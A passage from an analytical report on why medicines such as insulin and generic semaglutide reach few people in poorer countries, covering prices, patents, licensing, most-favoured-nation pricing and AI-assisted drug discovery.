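Insulin is the hormone that lets cells take up sugar from the blood. People with type 1 diabetes make almost none and soon die without injections. People with type 2, the more common form, make too little or respond to it poorly, and some eventually need injections too. Frederick Banting and Charles Best isolated insulin at the University of Toronto in 1921. They and their colleague James Collip sold the patent to the university for a dollar each, hoping to stop any company from monopolising the drug.

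A hundred years after insulin was discovered, half of the people who needed it for type 2 diabetes were not getting it, according to a WHO report covered in UN News' *Insulin still out of reach for many 100 years after its discovery*. The latest estimate, from the Clinton Health Access Initiative's *Insulin Market Memo* (2025), is that about 95 million people in low- and middle-income countries need insulin and 35 million, or 37%, get it. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that coverage has fallen, because the WHO's figure was for the whole world and the newer estimate assumes that many more people need the drug.

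About 54 million of the 95 million have a diagnosis, and 35 million of those get insulin.

0.57 × 0.65 ≈ 0.37

Treating everyone with a diagnosis would therefore raise coverage to 57%. The rest don't know they are ill, often because early type 2 diabetes causes no symptoms. Nearly everyone diagnosed with type 1 gets insulin, but only 3.8 million of the estimated 7.2 million people with the disease are on treatment. Many cases are found very late. Doctors in Ghana diagnosed Selasi Hormenoo with type 1 diabetes only in 2021, when she was in hospital in a coma, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Moves to Expand Access to Fast-Acting Insulin and Semaglutide*.

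### Why an old drug is still hard to get

Novo Nordisk, Eli Lilly and Sanofi sell more than 90% of the world's insulin and 83% of the insulin in low- and middle-income countries, according to *Estimated Sustainable Cost-Based Prices for Diabetes Medicines* (Barber, Gotham and colleagues, 2024). At least 40 companies make or market insulin, but many depend on agreements with these three, and only about ten are independent manufacturers. Living cells produce insulin, so a rival has to develop its own cell line and, until recently, often had to run a large trial. US regulators and the WHO no longer require that trial if laboratory tests and drug levels in the body show a close enough match to the existing product.

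Manufacturers have also kept replacing the product. They first extracted insulin from animals, then made human insulin in engineered microbes, and later altered the molecule to act faster or last longer. These altered versions, called analogues, suit many patients better. Most patents on the insulins themselves have expired, but companies have filed more than 70 further US patents on one analogue, insulin glargine. Injection pens have more active patents than the drugs inside them.

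Barber and colleagues estimated what insulin would cost if manufacturers charged only enough to cover their costs and a reasonable profit. In 12 countries, the lowest prices they found for insulin analogues were 1.3 to 39 times that amount. Some of the researchers work for MSF, which campaigns for lower prices, but some analogues cost less than human insulin in Chinese public tenders, which supports the idea that prices could fall.

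A low price alone has not gotten insulin to everyone who needs it. The lowest price for a vial of human insulin in India is within the range that Barber and colleagues consider sustainable. Yet in South Asia as a whole, only about 10 million of the 28 million people who need insulin get it.

Insulin can be the smallest part of the cost of treating diabetes. MSF pays $2 for a vial of 1,000 units. A patient who uses 50 units a day needs about 18 vials a year, which cost $37. Syringes and needles cost around $60 a year, and the blood sugar tests patients need to choose a safe dose cost at least $98. The total is about $195, so free insulin would reduce it by less than a fifth. That total is more than 11 times what governments in low-income countries spend on health per person.

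Many poorer countries have not registered all the insulins they need. Of 108 such countries, 27% had registered every insulin on the WHO's list of essential medicines and 22% had registered none, according to CIDRAP's *Low access to insulin in poor countries hinders diabetes care*. Supplies also run short. A patient in Dar es Salaam with health insurance, interviewed in *Scale-up insulin access urgently, drugmakers told*, said her hospital sometimes had so little insulin that it gave each patient only a few weekly doses.

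In sub-Saharan Africa, the Clinton Health Access Initiative also blames low public funding, the concentration of diabetes care in city hospitals, and fear of insulin among patients and health workers. HIV programmes overcame similar problems, but donors paid for that work.

### What the GLP-1 drugs cost

GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone that makes the body release more insulin after meals and reduces appetite. Novo Nordisk sells semaglutide as Ozempic for diabetes and as Wegovy for obesity. Lilly's tirzepatide, sold as Mounjaro and Zepbound, also imitates a second hormone. In the main trials, people with obesity lost about 15% of their weight on semaglutide and up to 21% on tirzepatide. Most people regain much of the weight after stopping, so patients may need the drugs for life.

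The table compares monthly prices of injectable semaglutide. The US prices come from Bloomberg Law's *Generic Ozempic Could Cost Less Than $3 a Month, Study Shows* (2026), and the foreign prices come from a review, *Adherence and Persistence with GLP-1-Based Therapies*.

| | Price per month |
|---|---|
| Wegovy, US list price | $1,349 |
| Ozempic, US list price | $1,028 |
| Both, US list price promised from January 2027 | $675 |
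| Wegovy, sold directly to US patients (most doses) | $349 |
| Wegovy, Germany | $328 |
| Ozempic, Japan | $169 |
| Estimated cost of a generic, including profit | $2 to $12 |

US prices have fallen because Novo Nordisk faces competition from Lilly and because the US government has pressed companies to match the prices they charge in other rich countries. Tirzepatide also has a higher list price in the US, at about $1,023 a month, compared with $444 in the Netherlands and $319 in Japan.

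Researchers at the University of Liverpool, including Andrew Hill, made the estimate in the last row, which is equal to $28 to $140 a year. They used much the same method as Hill's estimate for hepatitis C drugs. The semaglutide in a weekly dose costs between 1 and 12 cents, according to The Spokesman-Review, while an injection pen costs 30 cents to $2.50, so the price of generics depends heavily on the cost of the pen. Tablets would cost more, at $186 to $380 a year, because the body absorbs so little semaglutide from the gut that patients need far more of it.

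In September 2025, the WHO added semaglutide, tirzepatide and two older GLP-1 drugs to its list of essential medicines. The listing covers people with type 2 diabetes who also have obesity and heart or kidney disease. It advises governments on what to provide but comes with no funding. In December, a WHO guideline recommended the drugs for long-term treatment of obesity in adults. The recommendation was conditional, partly because of the cost and the lack of long-term evidence. The WHO expected that by 2030 the drugs would reach fewer than 10% of the people who could benefit.

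### What happened when protection ended

Semaglutide's main patent expired in India, China and Brazil in March 2026. In Canada, where Novo Nordisk had let its patent lapse years earlier, separate protection for the drug's trial data ended in January. According to the Liverpool research, reported in *Generic semaglutide could cost just $40 a year* (Koehn, 2026), generic companies could legally sell the injection in up to 162 countries by the end of the year. Those countries have 47% of the world's people with obesity. The United States is not among them, because its patents last into the 2030s.

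India had the largest rush of new products. Monthly semaglutide sales rose from 114,000 units in February to about 434,000 in September, according to Business Standard's *Semaglutide mkt settles into steady growth six months after patent expiry* (2026). Generics made up 74% of the total. Revenue grew more slowly, from 480 million to 1.13 billion rupees, so the average price per unit fell 38%, from about 4,200 rupees to 2,600 (under $30). The average includes Novo Nordisk's own products, so patients who switched to a generic probably saved more.

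There are fewer manufacturers than brands. Torrent, for example, sells injections made by three other companies. One is Dr. Reddy's, which also made the first generic lenacapavir. In July Dr. Reddy's found a problem with the active ingredient in some batches, and Torrent recalled the affected pens, according to IANS's *Torrent Pharma recalls select Semalix injection batches* (2026). Dr. Reddy's resumed supplies on 30 November, nearly five months later (Reuters' *India’s Dr Reddy’s resumes commercial supplies of semaglutide* (2026)).

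The interruption mattered most in Canada, which had few other suppliers. By the end of June, Canada had approved three generics, including the first for weight loss, from the Canadian company Apotex (The Canadian Press' *Canada approves first generic semaglutide injection for weight loss* (2026)). But Dr. Reddy's had to recall some of its product there because of an impurity and, separately, a packaging and labelling error. In September, Novo Nordisk (2026) pointed to the limited supply of generics when it assured Canadians that it had enough Ozempic. Novo Nordisk benefits from that message, but in October Dr. Reddy's managers also said that Canada had too little generic competition.

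China could have much stronger competition. IQVIA's *your questions answered off patent semaglutide in 2026* (2026) reports that 25 Chinese companies are in the field and 13 of them make semaglutide by chemical synthesis instead of growing it in cells. Some regulators treat the synthetic version as an ordinary generic, which makes approval easier. Semaglutide is therefore harder to copy than an HIV pill but much easier than a gene therapy.

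Brazil approved the first competing product, from the local company EMS, in late May. By September it had registered 25 GLP-1 pens, 14 of them that year. The health minister said that a month's treatment, which used to cost 1,700 to 2,000 reais, now cost 300 to 400 reais (about $60 to $80) in pharmacies (Brandão, 2026, *Governo pede à Conitec incorporação de canetas emagrecedoras no SUS*).

Generic semaglutide is reaching the poorest countries later. Dr. Reddy's planned to supply 6 to 7 million pens to ten countries between October 2026 and March 2027, most of them to Canada. Hetero has begun exporting to Africa, Asia and the Middle East. Biocon and Ajanta have agreed to supply 26 countries in Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia, but are still waiting for approvals and don't expect sales before April 2027, according to Business Standard's *Indian drugmakers take generic semaglutide battle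 to overseas markets* (2026).

Patent expiry brought semaglutide prices down within months, but only after a long wait. Novo Nordisk filed the patent in 2006 and won its first approval in December 2017, which left just over eight years of protection. Faster research could lengthen the protection after approval. If AI helped a company get from patent to approval in three years, a 20-year patent would protect the drug for another 17. Expiry also opens only the older drug to generic competition. Tirzepatide, which works better, stays under patent for years, much as insulin analogues did after human insulin became cheap.

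### Who is paying

In India, most buyers appear to pay for the drugs themselves. A Mumbai surgeon told Business Standard that the generics had made treatment affordable for many more people. But if each unit is a month's treatment, September's sales were enough for at most 434,000 people. That equals about 0.5% of India's roughly 90 million adults with diabetes, and some buyers use the drug only to lose weight. Growth slowed after April, and by June companies were struggling to find new patients and keep them on treatment, according to Business Today's *Why is India’s obesity drug market thinning despite the GLP 1 rush?* (2026).

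Brazil is trying to extend the price cuts to its public health system, which is free to patients. The committee that advises the system on new treatments rejected the drugs in August 2025 because they cost too much. In June 2026 Novo Nordisk offered the government a 59% discount on Wegovy, and the health ministry planned a study of 250 patients (Felix (2026), in *Semaglutida no SUS*). In September, after retail prices had fallen, the ministry asked the committee to reconsider.

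The minister spoke of treating "millions" for 1.5 billion reais a year, but had not said who would qualify or when treatment would start, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Ministro da Saúde prevê caneta emagrecedora no SUS para 'milhões'* (2026). Treating two million people on that budget would require a price of about 62 reais ($12) a month, less than a quarter of what pharmacies charge. The ministry expects bulk orders and local production to cut prices by up to 90% (Viegas, 2026, *Ministério estima R$ 1,5 bi para oferecer canetas emagrecedoras no SUS*). A 90% cut from current pharmacy prices would be more than enough to reach $12, which is at the top of the Liverpool estimate of what a generic costs to supply.

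For a low-income country, such a difference in price would decide whether a public programme was possible. Suppose one person in 20 needed semaglutide. At $28 a year, treating them all would cost $1.40 per head of population, or 8% of the $17 per head in the government's health budget. At the average Indian price, it would take roughly the entire budget. In 2026 the WHO took a step towards cheaper bulk buying by inviting generic manufacturers to apply for prequalification, which pooled purchasers require. But there is no equivalent of the Global Fund ready to buy the generics.

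Companies' plans for newer diabetes drugs do little to fill this gap. In November 2026, the Access to Medicine Foundation found that 10 of 19 late-stage projects had a plan for access in poorer countries. Seven of those plans dealt only with registration, in an average of four countries, and just two included measures to make the price fair.

GLP-1 drugs could make insulin harder to get. The Access to Medicine Foundation argues that manufacturers are moving resources from insulin to these more profitable drugs. Demand for insulin is also levelling off in richer middle-income countries as patients switch to GLP-1 drugs, while the number of people who need insulin keeps growing in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. The three companies that supply most of the world's insulin will therefore depend more on the customers who can pay least.

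## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the seven cases. Pneumococcal vaccine stands in for the childhood vaccines, and the two diabetes drugs have a row each.

| Product | First approval | First use in poorer countries | Early or list price, then lowest | Who pays in poorer countries | Latest coverage | Years to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 1996 | 1998 (Uganda) | $10,000–15,000 a year, then $83 | Donors and governments | 78% worldwide | 20 |
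| Hepatitis C cure | 2013 | 2014 (Egypt) | $84,000 a course, then under $60 | Governments and patients | 20% worldwide | Not yet (under 10 in Egypt) |
| Lenacapavir for HIV prevention | 2025 | 2025 (Zambia, Eswatini) | About $100 a year for donors, then $40 | Donors | 0.6% of the UN target for PrEP | Not yet |
| Pneumococcal vaccine | 2000 | 2009 | Up to $7 a dose for Gavi, then $2 | Donors and governments | 71% of infants worldwide | About 19 in Gavi countries |
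| COVID-19 vaccines | 2020 | 2021 | Free to poorer countries through COVAX | Donors and governments | 59% in lower-middle-income countries, 27% in low-income ones (2023) | Under 3 in lower-middle-income countries |
| Casgevy | 2023 | None | $2.2 million, no lower public price | Nobody yet | About 0.3% of eligible patients where approved | Not yet |
| Insulin | Isolated in 1921 | Unclear | Now about $37 a year for MSF | Governments and patients | 37% in low- and middle-income countries | Not in a century |
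| Semaglutide | 2017 | Generics from 2026 | $1,028 a month, then under $30 in India | Mostly patients | At most 0.5% of Indian adults with diabetes | Not yet |

Amodei's forecast implies about 50% coverage within ten years. Only COVID-19 vaccines reached that level in time across a whole income group, lower-middle-income countries. No product in the table reached half of the people who needed it across low-income countries within ten years. Lenacapavir, Casgevy and semaglutide could still do so, since none is ten years old.

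Past medicines seem to have spread faster when measured from a later starting point. HIV treatment reached half of eligible patients eight years after large-scale funding began, and pneumococcal vaccine reached half of infants in Gavi countries about ten years after the broader versions came out. So the forecast is close to the best that past programmes achieved once someone had agreed to pay.

### Why some were faster

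A large payer seems to matter most. Hepatitis C treatment is shorter than HIV treatment and became cheap sooner, but it had no donors on the same scale and has reached a much smaller share of patients. Every product in the table that passed 50% anywhere had governments or donors paying most of the bill.

Money helps less if nobody knows who is ill. Egypt had cheap hepatitis C drugs and a willing government, but it still had to test all its adults to keep finding patients. Vaccines avoid this problem because health workers can offer them to everyone of the right age without a diagnosis.

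The number and type of visits a medicine requires also matter. Gavi buys both pneumococcal and HPV vaccines, but only the pneumococcal vaccine fits into babies' existing clinic visits, and its coverage is far higher. Among the gene therapies, Zolgensma, which is given as a single infusion, has reached many more patients than Casgevy, which requires a long series of appointments.

How easily a medicine can be copied strongly affects its price, but less reliably affects how many people get it. HIV pills, hepatitis C pills and semaglutide all became much cheaper once rivals could sell them, but most people with hepatitis C still go untreated. COVID-19 vaccines were hard to copy, yet they spread faster than anything else in the table because governments paid for enormous production.

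Political pressure works mostly through the other factors. With HIV, activists helped bring down prices and persuade donors to pay. The factors overlap so much that eight products are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

### How soon new drugs go on sale

These products are also famous, partly because people fought over them, so an ordinary new drug may do worse. In *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman (2016) tracked when 642 drugs, first sold between 1983 and 2002, reached up to 76 countries. They counted a drug as launched in a country once any product with its active ingredient, including a generic, was on sale there.

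The table gives their results by country income. The percentages are shares of all possible launches, counting one per drug in each country. Priority drugs are those that US regulators reviewed faster because they promised a significant improvement.

| | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched within 10 years, all drugs | 27% | 39% | 47% |
| Launched within 10 years, priority drugs | 39% | 51% | 63% |
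| Years until a quarter of launches, all drugs | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Years until a quarter of launches, priority drugs | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Some of the missing launches did no harm, because a better drug had come along or the disease was rare in that country. Still, even if every priority drug on sale in a low-income country had reached everyone who needed it, average coverage after ten years would have been only about 39%.

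To estimate the effect of patents and other policies, the researchers modelled the rate at which drugs not yet on sale in a country launch there:

h(t) = α × t^(α−1) × e^(xβ)

Here t is the time since the drug's first launch anywhere, x stands for the country's patent rules, price controls, income and other features, and β measures how much each matters. The researchers estimated α at about 0.61. Because this is below 1, the launch rate falls over time. After ten years it is about 40% of what it was after one year, so a drug that does not reach a country early may never be launched there.

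Countries that granted product patents (patents on the medicine itself) of 18 years or more got new drugs sooner. Cockburn and colleagues' main estimate is that such patents shorten the wait by about 55%, compared with no product patents. But the size of the effect depends on the model. In the version with the most controls, the time for a quarter of drugs to reach a low-income country falls from 8.9 years to 6.1, or by 31%. In another version, meant to account for other differences between countries with strong and weak patents, it falls to 2.7 years. Strict price controls lengthen the wait by at least 25%.

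Other policies were also associated with faster launches. India used to grant only short patents on manufacturing methods, which left its companies free to make the same drug in a different way. In the model, that kind of patent shortens the wait by about 25%, although few countries had it. Adopting the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines is associated with a wait about 28% shorter, close to the 31% for long product patents. The data end in 2002, the year the Global Fund began work, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when a large donor promises to buy.

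### Patents and prices in India

India's change of law in 2005 let economists study how patents affect prices. Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia (2006), in *Estimating the Effects of Global Patent Protection in Pharmaceuticals*, predicted this effect using 1999 and 2000 sales of quinolones, a family of antibiotics. Indian companies were then selling their own versions of quinolones that were still under patent in the United States. The researchers estimated how buyers switched between products when prices changed, then simulated the market without the Indian versions.

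Without price regulation, foreign companies' prices would have risen by 100 to 400%. Even if the government had held prices at their old level, India would have lost about $305 million a year, or half the annual sales of all antibiotics of this general type. Part of that loss would have been in convenience, because Indian companies' products were available in more places. A more cautious estimate of the loss, counting only price rises, was 24% of sales. Foreign companies would have gained $53 million a year without price regulation and less than $20 million with it, so patients would have lost far more than the patent holders gained.

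The actual effects were much milder. Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal (2016), in *The Market Impacts of Pharmaceutical Product Patents in Developing Countries*, tracked about 1,000 medicines in India from 2003 to 2011, by which time about a third had a patent. Because the patent office made its decisions at different times, the researchers could compare the change in a medicine's price after its patent with price trends for other medicines. After a patent, prices rose by about 3% on average, or 6% in a smaller group of newer drugs. The quantity sold hardly changed, and about 15 companies sold each patented medicine both before and after the patent.

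The simulation removed Indian competitors from the market, whereas the real law let companies that were already making a medicine continue if they paid a royalty. The government could also control prices or issue compulsory licences. It rarely did either, but the threat may have restrained companies. The small price rise is therefore evidence about how a cautious patent law affects drugs that already had generics.

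A new drug would have no such competitors. Duggan and colleagues suggest that medicines with only one seller in 2005 are a better guide to future drugs, and their prices rose by about 20% after a patent. Even that may be too low, because a medicine with a single seller had little competition for a patent to remove. The 20% does not measure how far its price would have fallen if other companies had copied it. The study also found little sign that the new patents brought drugs to India sooner. That is what one would expect if the patents added little to companies' profits.

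### Licences that nobody uses

Voluntary licences could combine the incentive of a patent with the low price of a generic. *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2020) tests how well this works, using data on 173 products for HIV, hepatitis C and tuberculosis in 129 low- and middle-income countries between 2005 and 2018. It compares changes after a drug's patents in a country entered the Medicines Patent Pool with changes over the same period for drugs and countries outside the pool.

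Adding a drug to the pool for a country made it more than five times as likely that at least one generic company had a licence for it there. To check whether the pool had just picked drugs that companies would have licensed anyway, the researchers also compared them with drugs for which the pool had opened negotiations and failed, and found a similar effect. The effect also held when they compared countries just below the upper-middle-income line with countries just above it, which the pool usually leaves out.

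The number of countries in a licence is a poor measure of access, because sales rose much less than licences. In the countries with sales data, none of them in sub-Saharan Africa, the chance of a licence was more than seven times higher, but the chance that a licensed company launched the drug rose by only 40%. Because the pool licenses a long list of countries together, a manufacturer interested in a few large markets also gets the rights to all the others, where it may never pay to register the drug. Patent holders also became less active in countries covered by the pool. With hepatitis C drugs, too, many countries that could legally buy generics ordered very few.

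### How patents can speed launch and raise prices

These findings are compatible because they concern different steps. To launch a drug in a country, a company has to pay to register it and set up distribution. It is more likely to launch if a patent will keep competitors out long enough for it to earn that money back. The same lack of competition keeps the price high after launch. Cockburn and colleagues point out that policies that speed launch also raise prices.

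An invented example shows how the two effects can cancel out. Suppose that without a patent, a drug reaches a poor country nine years after its first approval elsewhere, and 40% of patients can afford it. With a patent it arrives after six years, but only 10% can afford it until the patent ends in year ten. Generics then raise the share to 40%. Over the first 20 years, the average patient gets the following years of treatment:

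- Without a patent: 11 × 0.40 = 4.4
- With a patent: (4 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.40) = 4.4

If faster research leaves 17 years of patent protection after approval instead of ten, the average patient in the poor country gets (17 × 0.10) + (3 × 0.40) = 2.9 years of treatment, even if the company launches the drug there on the day of its first approval. Faster research could therefore cause patents to deprive poor patients of more years of treatment, unless a licence or a discount lowers the price before the patent ends.

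A large buyer can make a launch worthwhile without a patent, as donors did for generic HIV drugs.

### Who gets the value

Philipson and Jena (2005), in *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?*, estimated that the inventors of HIV drugs kept only 5% of the social gain from them, despite high prices. The social gain is what the drugs are worth to patients, in longer and healthier lives, minus the cost of supplying them. According to Reason's *Drug Companies Don't Get Enough Money*, the researchers put the value of the drugs at nearly $1.4 trillion and companies' lifetime sales at $74 billion. They also ask whether larger rewards would lead to more new drugs.

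The estimate includes only gains to patients and companies. In a later paper, Philipson, Mechoulan and Jena added the value that other people place on patients getting treated. For illustration, they set this value at about a quarter of the gain to patients, which would lower the companies' share to roughly 4%.

For access, the more important omission is the people who never got the drugs. Suppose a drug is worth $20,000 to each of 100 patients who buy it for $1,000. Ignoring production costs, the company keeps 5% of the gain. It still keeps 5% if another 1,000 patients cannot afford the drug, because people who go untreated add nothing to either side of the calculation. Measuring value by what people would pay also gives less weight to the poor, who can pay less for an extra year of life. So a low share for companies does not show that the other 95% is spread widely. (Whether research costs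 explain the prices is a separate question.)

### Rich and poor within a country

A country's average coverage can hide large gaps between its rich and poor. In *Explaining trends in inequities* (2000), the Brazilian epidemiologist Cesar Victora and colleagues proposed the inverse equity hypothesis, based on studies of child health in Brazil. According to this hypothesis, new health measures reach better-off people first because they tend to live nearer to good clinics, hear about new treatments sooner and can pay for them. The gap between rich and poor therefore widens at first, and closes only once most of the better-off have the treatment and the poor start to catch up.

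Victora, Joseph and colleagues tested this in *The Inverse Equity Hypothesis* (2018), using data on the share of births in health facilities from 286 national surveys in 89 low- and middle-income countries. The richest fifth were well ahead of everyone else where this share was low, while the main pattern where it exceeded about 60% was that the poorest fifth lagged behind. The gap was widest at around 50%, so a country that only just met a 50% target could be at its most unequal. However, births in health facilities depend on roads and staff as well as money, and a pill or vaccine may spread more evenly.

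Bed nets against malaria show that governments can avoid much of this inequality. *Increasing Coverage and Decreasing Inequity in Insecticide-Treated Bed Net Use* (Noor, Amin and colleagues, 2007) tracked net use among rural Kenyan children. When families mostly had to buy treated nets, children in the least poor homes were about five times as likely to sleep under one as children in the poorest homes. After the government gave nets away in a mass campaign in 2006, about two-thirds of children in each group used them.

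How people pay probably determines which pattern a new medicine follows. Most buyers of semaglutide in India appear to pay for it themselves, so better-off patients are likely to get it first. Egypt, by contrast, gave hepatitis C drugs free to people without insurance. Under the hypothesis, there is no reason to expect the gap to close if coverage stalls at a low level, as it has for insulin.

### Most-favoured-nation pricing

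In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to bring US drug prices into line with those in comparable countries. This is a most-favoured-nation policy, meaning that the buyer pays no more than the seller charges other buyers in a chosen group. Some global health experts fear that the policy will make companies less willing to use tiered pricing.

*What Trump's Most-Favored-Nation Deal Means for Drug Prices* (Semuels, 2026) reports that 26 companies had agreed by the end of August 2026 to offer such prices to Medicaid in return for tariff relief. In September, the administration was preparing to announce that all 50 states would get them for certain drugs, according to *White House claims drug pricing progress* (Lim, 2026).

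The government has also finalised GLOBE, a compulsory scheme for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Companies will owe rebates if their US prices exceed a benchmark drawn from 19 countries (Grossi, 2026, *CMS Finalizes Mandatory GLOBE Model to Test Lower Part B Drug Costs*). GLOBE is due to start on 1 January 2027 and will apply to some expensive drugs that doctors administer, in areas with about a quarter of the patients in traditional Medicare. It excludes certain cell and gene therapies. The industry's US trade group sued on 7 October to block it, according to Morningstar's *Pharmaceutical Group Sues Trump Administration to Block Medicare Drug-Pricing Rule* (2026). A similar proposal, GUARD, would cover Medicare's prescription drug plans (Vogel, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Medicare spending and most-favored-nation pricing models*).

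The direct threat to the poorest countries is small. The Medicaid scheme compares US prices with those in the other six G7 countries, Denmark and Switzerland, according to *Cost-effectiveness thresholds used in the United States vs most favored nations*. The price target that officials set in 2025 used only OECD countries whose economic output per person was at least 60% of the US level. No low- or middle-income country is close to that. A company can therefore sell a drug cheaply in Malawi without having to lower its US price to match.

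The indirect threat is more serious, because many governments base their prices on what other countries pay. Semuels cites research by Luca Maini of Harvard, who found that when European governments did this, companies delayed launches in some lower-income European countries to avoid having to match those countries' prices elsewhere. Think Global Health's *Executive Order to Lower U.S. Drug Prices Could Hurt the Poorest Countries* warns that middle-income countries could copy the US policy and demand the prices that the poorest countries get. Companies might then raise those prices or offer fewer discounts, including to the Global Fund and Gavi. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that the US policy has caused it.

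Companies may also have less reason to recover money elsewhere than the size of the US cuts suggests. The terms of the deals are secret, and Britain has already agreed to pay more for new drugs. *Taking stock of most-favored nation deals* (Kirson, Dooley and colleagues, 2026) reports that drug companies' share prices mostly rose when Pfizer announced the first agreement, so investors apparently did not expect it to hurt the companies much.

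Tiered pricing was incomplete even before these deals. *Prices and Affordability of Essential Medicines* compared 549 medicines in 72 markets in 2022. Poorer countries paid less in cash terms but more after adjusting for what money buys locally.

Middle-income countries that rely on discounts from the original manufacturer are most at risk. Brazil, for example, is still bargaining with Gilead over lenacapavir. Countries that can buy licensed generics have more protection, because independent manufacturers set those prices. A government that wanted to match the $40 price of lenacapavir in Zambia would be comparing Gilead's price with Dr. Reddy's generic price.

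## Medicines found with AI

In most of the earlier cases, the longest delays came after a regulator had approved the medicine. AI has so far saved time mainly at the start of development, in the search for a molecule worth testing in people.

### What AI speeds up

The search for a new medicine usually starts with a target, often a protein that helps cause the disease. Chemists look for a compound that blocks the target, then adjust it so that the body absorbs it well and it does little harm. They finish by choosing a preclinical candidate, the compound that goes into the last safety tests before human trials. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, the whole search usually takes 2.5 to 4 years, but its own programmes take 12 to 18 months and test only 60 to 200 molecules each. Insilico has an interest in that comparison, and even if it is right, AI shortens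 the search by only one to three years.

Insilico's scientists took about 18 months to get from target to candidate for rentosertib, the company's most advanced drug, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Testing it in people is taking much longer. Insilico registered the first human trial in November 2021 and dosed the first patient in Phase 3, the large trial that regulators usually require, on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well, by which time testing in people would have taken eight or nine years.

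Some AI tools are meant to help with trials too. Insilico uses one to predict how its trials will turn out, and scientists in Cape Town are linking AI to the models that predict safe doses. But there is little sign yet that these tools shorten trials. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial treats each patient for 52 weeks, which is about as long as Amodei thinks all the trials of a drug with a large effect could take. Software can help to find patients and analyse the results, but it can't shorten the 52 weeks of treatment.

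Faster discovery may therefore mostly add to the number of drugs waiting for trials. Insilico has chosen 31 preclinical candidates. Regulators have cleared 13 of them for trials in people, and one has reached Phase 3. Faster discovery also does not help get a drug registered or paid for after approval.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of older people in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. One of Insilico's AI systems analysed data from scarred tissue, along with scientific papers and patents, and ranked TNIK, an enzyme involved in scarring and inflammation, as a promising target. A second system then generated molecules to block it.

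In the Phase 2a trial, researchers at 22 sites in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug. The amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest once-daily dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres on the placebo. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, describes this as possibly the first peer-reviewed result of its kind for a drug whose target and molecule both came from generative AI.

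The result is promising but far from proof that the drug works. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual cases could have shifted the average, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about as common on the drug as on the placebo, although *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* mentions rare cases of liver toxicity. The Phase 3 trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients, which should settle much of this.

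Insilico, which is listed in Hong Kong, owns rentosertib. A Beijing hospital is leading the Phase 3 trial, and Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* also mentions a separate study in the United States. Chinese patients may therefore get the drug before Americans do, which would reverse the usual order. Insilico can decide where to register the drug and what to charge, as Gilead did with its hepatitis C cure.

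Two older drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the disease but do not reverse it. They are about to get cheaper as their patents run out, and an expert quoted by Drug Discovery News expects them to be hard to displace. Over the next decade, most patients in poor countries will probably have a better chance of getting a cheap generic of one of these drugs than of getting rentosertib.

### Free tools for neglected diseases

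Medicines for Malaria Venture, a non-profit that develops malaria drugs, uses AI to develop drugs for diseases that offer companies little profit. In March 2026, it and the London company deepmirror launched Drug Design for Global Health (dd4gh) with money from the Gates Foundation. The platform is free for researchers working on malaria, tuberculosis and neglected tropical diseases.

In an interview for *Can AI Democratize the Global Fight Against Malaria?* (Sassmannshausen, 2025), Jeremy Burrows, MMV's head of drug discovery, explained how the software works. A researcher uploads laboratory results. The software generates new chemical structures and scores them with models trained on those results and on MMV's own data. It can narrow thousands of options to perhaps 20 compounds, which the researcher makes and tests. The new results go back into the models, so the next round of predictions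 should be better.

African laboratories can wait a long time for imported chemicals, so Dd4gh also includes information on which ingredients are available locally and favours compounds that a laboratory can make quickly. MMV and deepmirror adapted Dd4gh with the help of 45 scientists in Geneva and, in Accra, another 30 from seven African countries, according to *3 ways AI can support drug innovation and global research equity* (Donini, Burrows and Laleu, 2025).

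So far, the published evidence for dd4gh is mainly praise from people who tested it. In *New Open Source AI Platform Aims to Accelerate Malaria Drug Discovery*, Cullinan (2026) quotes Godwin Dziwornu, a chemist at the University of Cape Town, who says that dd4gh helps him decide which compounds to make and saves "precious time and resources". MMV and deepmirror do not appear to have announced a drug candidate from it. This is unsurprising after eight months, since even Insilico needs at least a year to find one.

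Older tools give some idea of what to expect. MMV also offers a free program that predicts whether a compound will act against the malaria parasite. Burrows says that in validation tests it increased the hit rate, the share of compounds that prove active, tenfold. With that increase, a laboratory that would normally test about 1,000 compounds to find an active one would need to test about 100. H3D, a drug discovery centre in Cape Town, had no AI expertise of its own until 2021. It now screens compounds for malaria and tuberculosis with a program that needs little computing power, and retrains its models every six months, according to the centre's founder, Chibale (2026), in *The Role of AI in Drug Discovery in Africa*.

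Even with free software, these researchers still have to pay for laboratories, chemicals and trained staff. TechInformed reports that global funding for research on neglected diseases was $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak. More than 70% of the 2022 total went to HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which leaves little for the other diseases that dd4gh covers.

Most academic chemists have no route for getting a promising compound to patients, and MMV offers one. It works with drug companies on later development, and says that medicines it helped develop have reached 1.3 billion people since 1999. The licences for dd4gh allow only non-commercial research, so a company that wanted to develop a compound found with it would need a separate deal, and the terms of that deal would decide the medicine's price.

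### Does cheaper research mean cheaper medicines?

Drug companies often say that high prices pay for research. If prices depended on research costs, AI could lower drug prices by making research cheaper.

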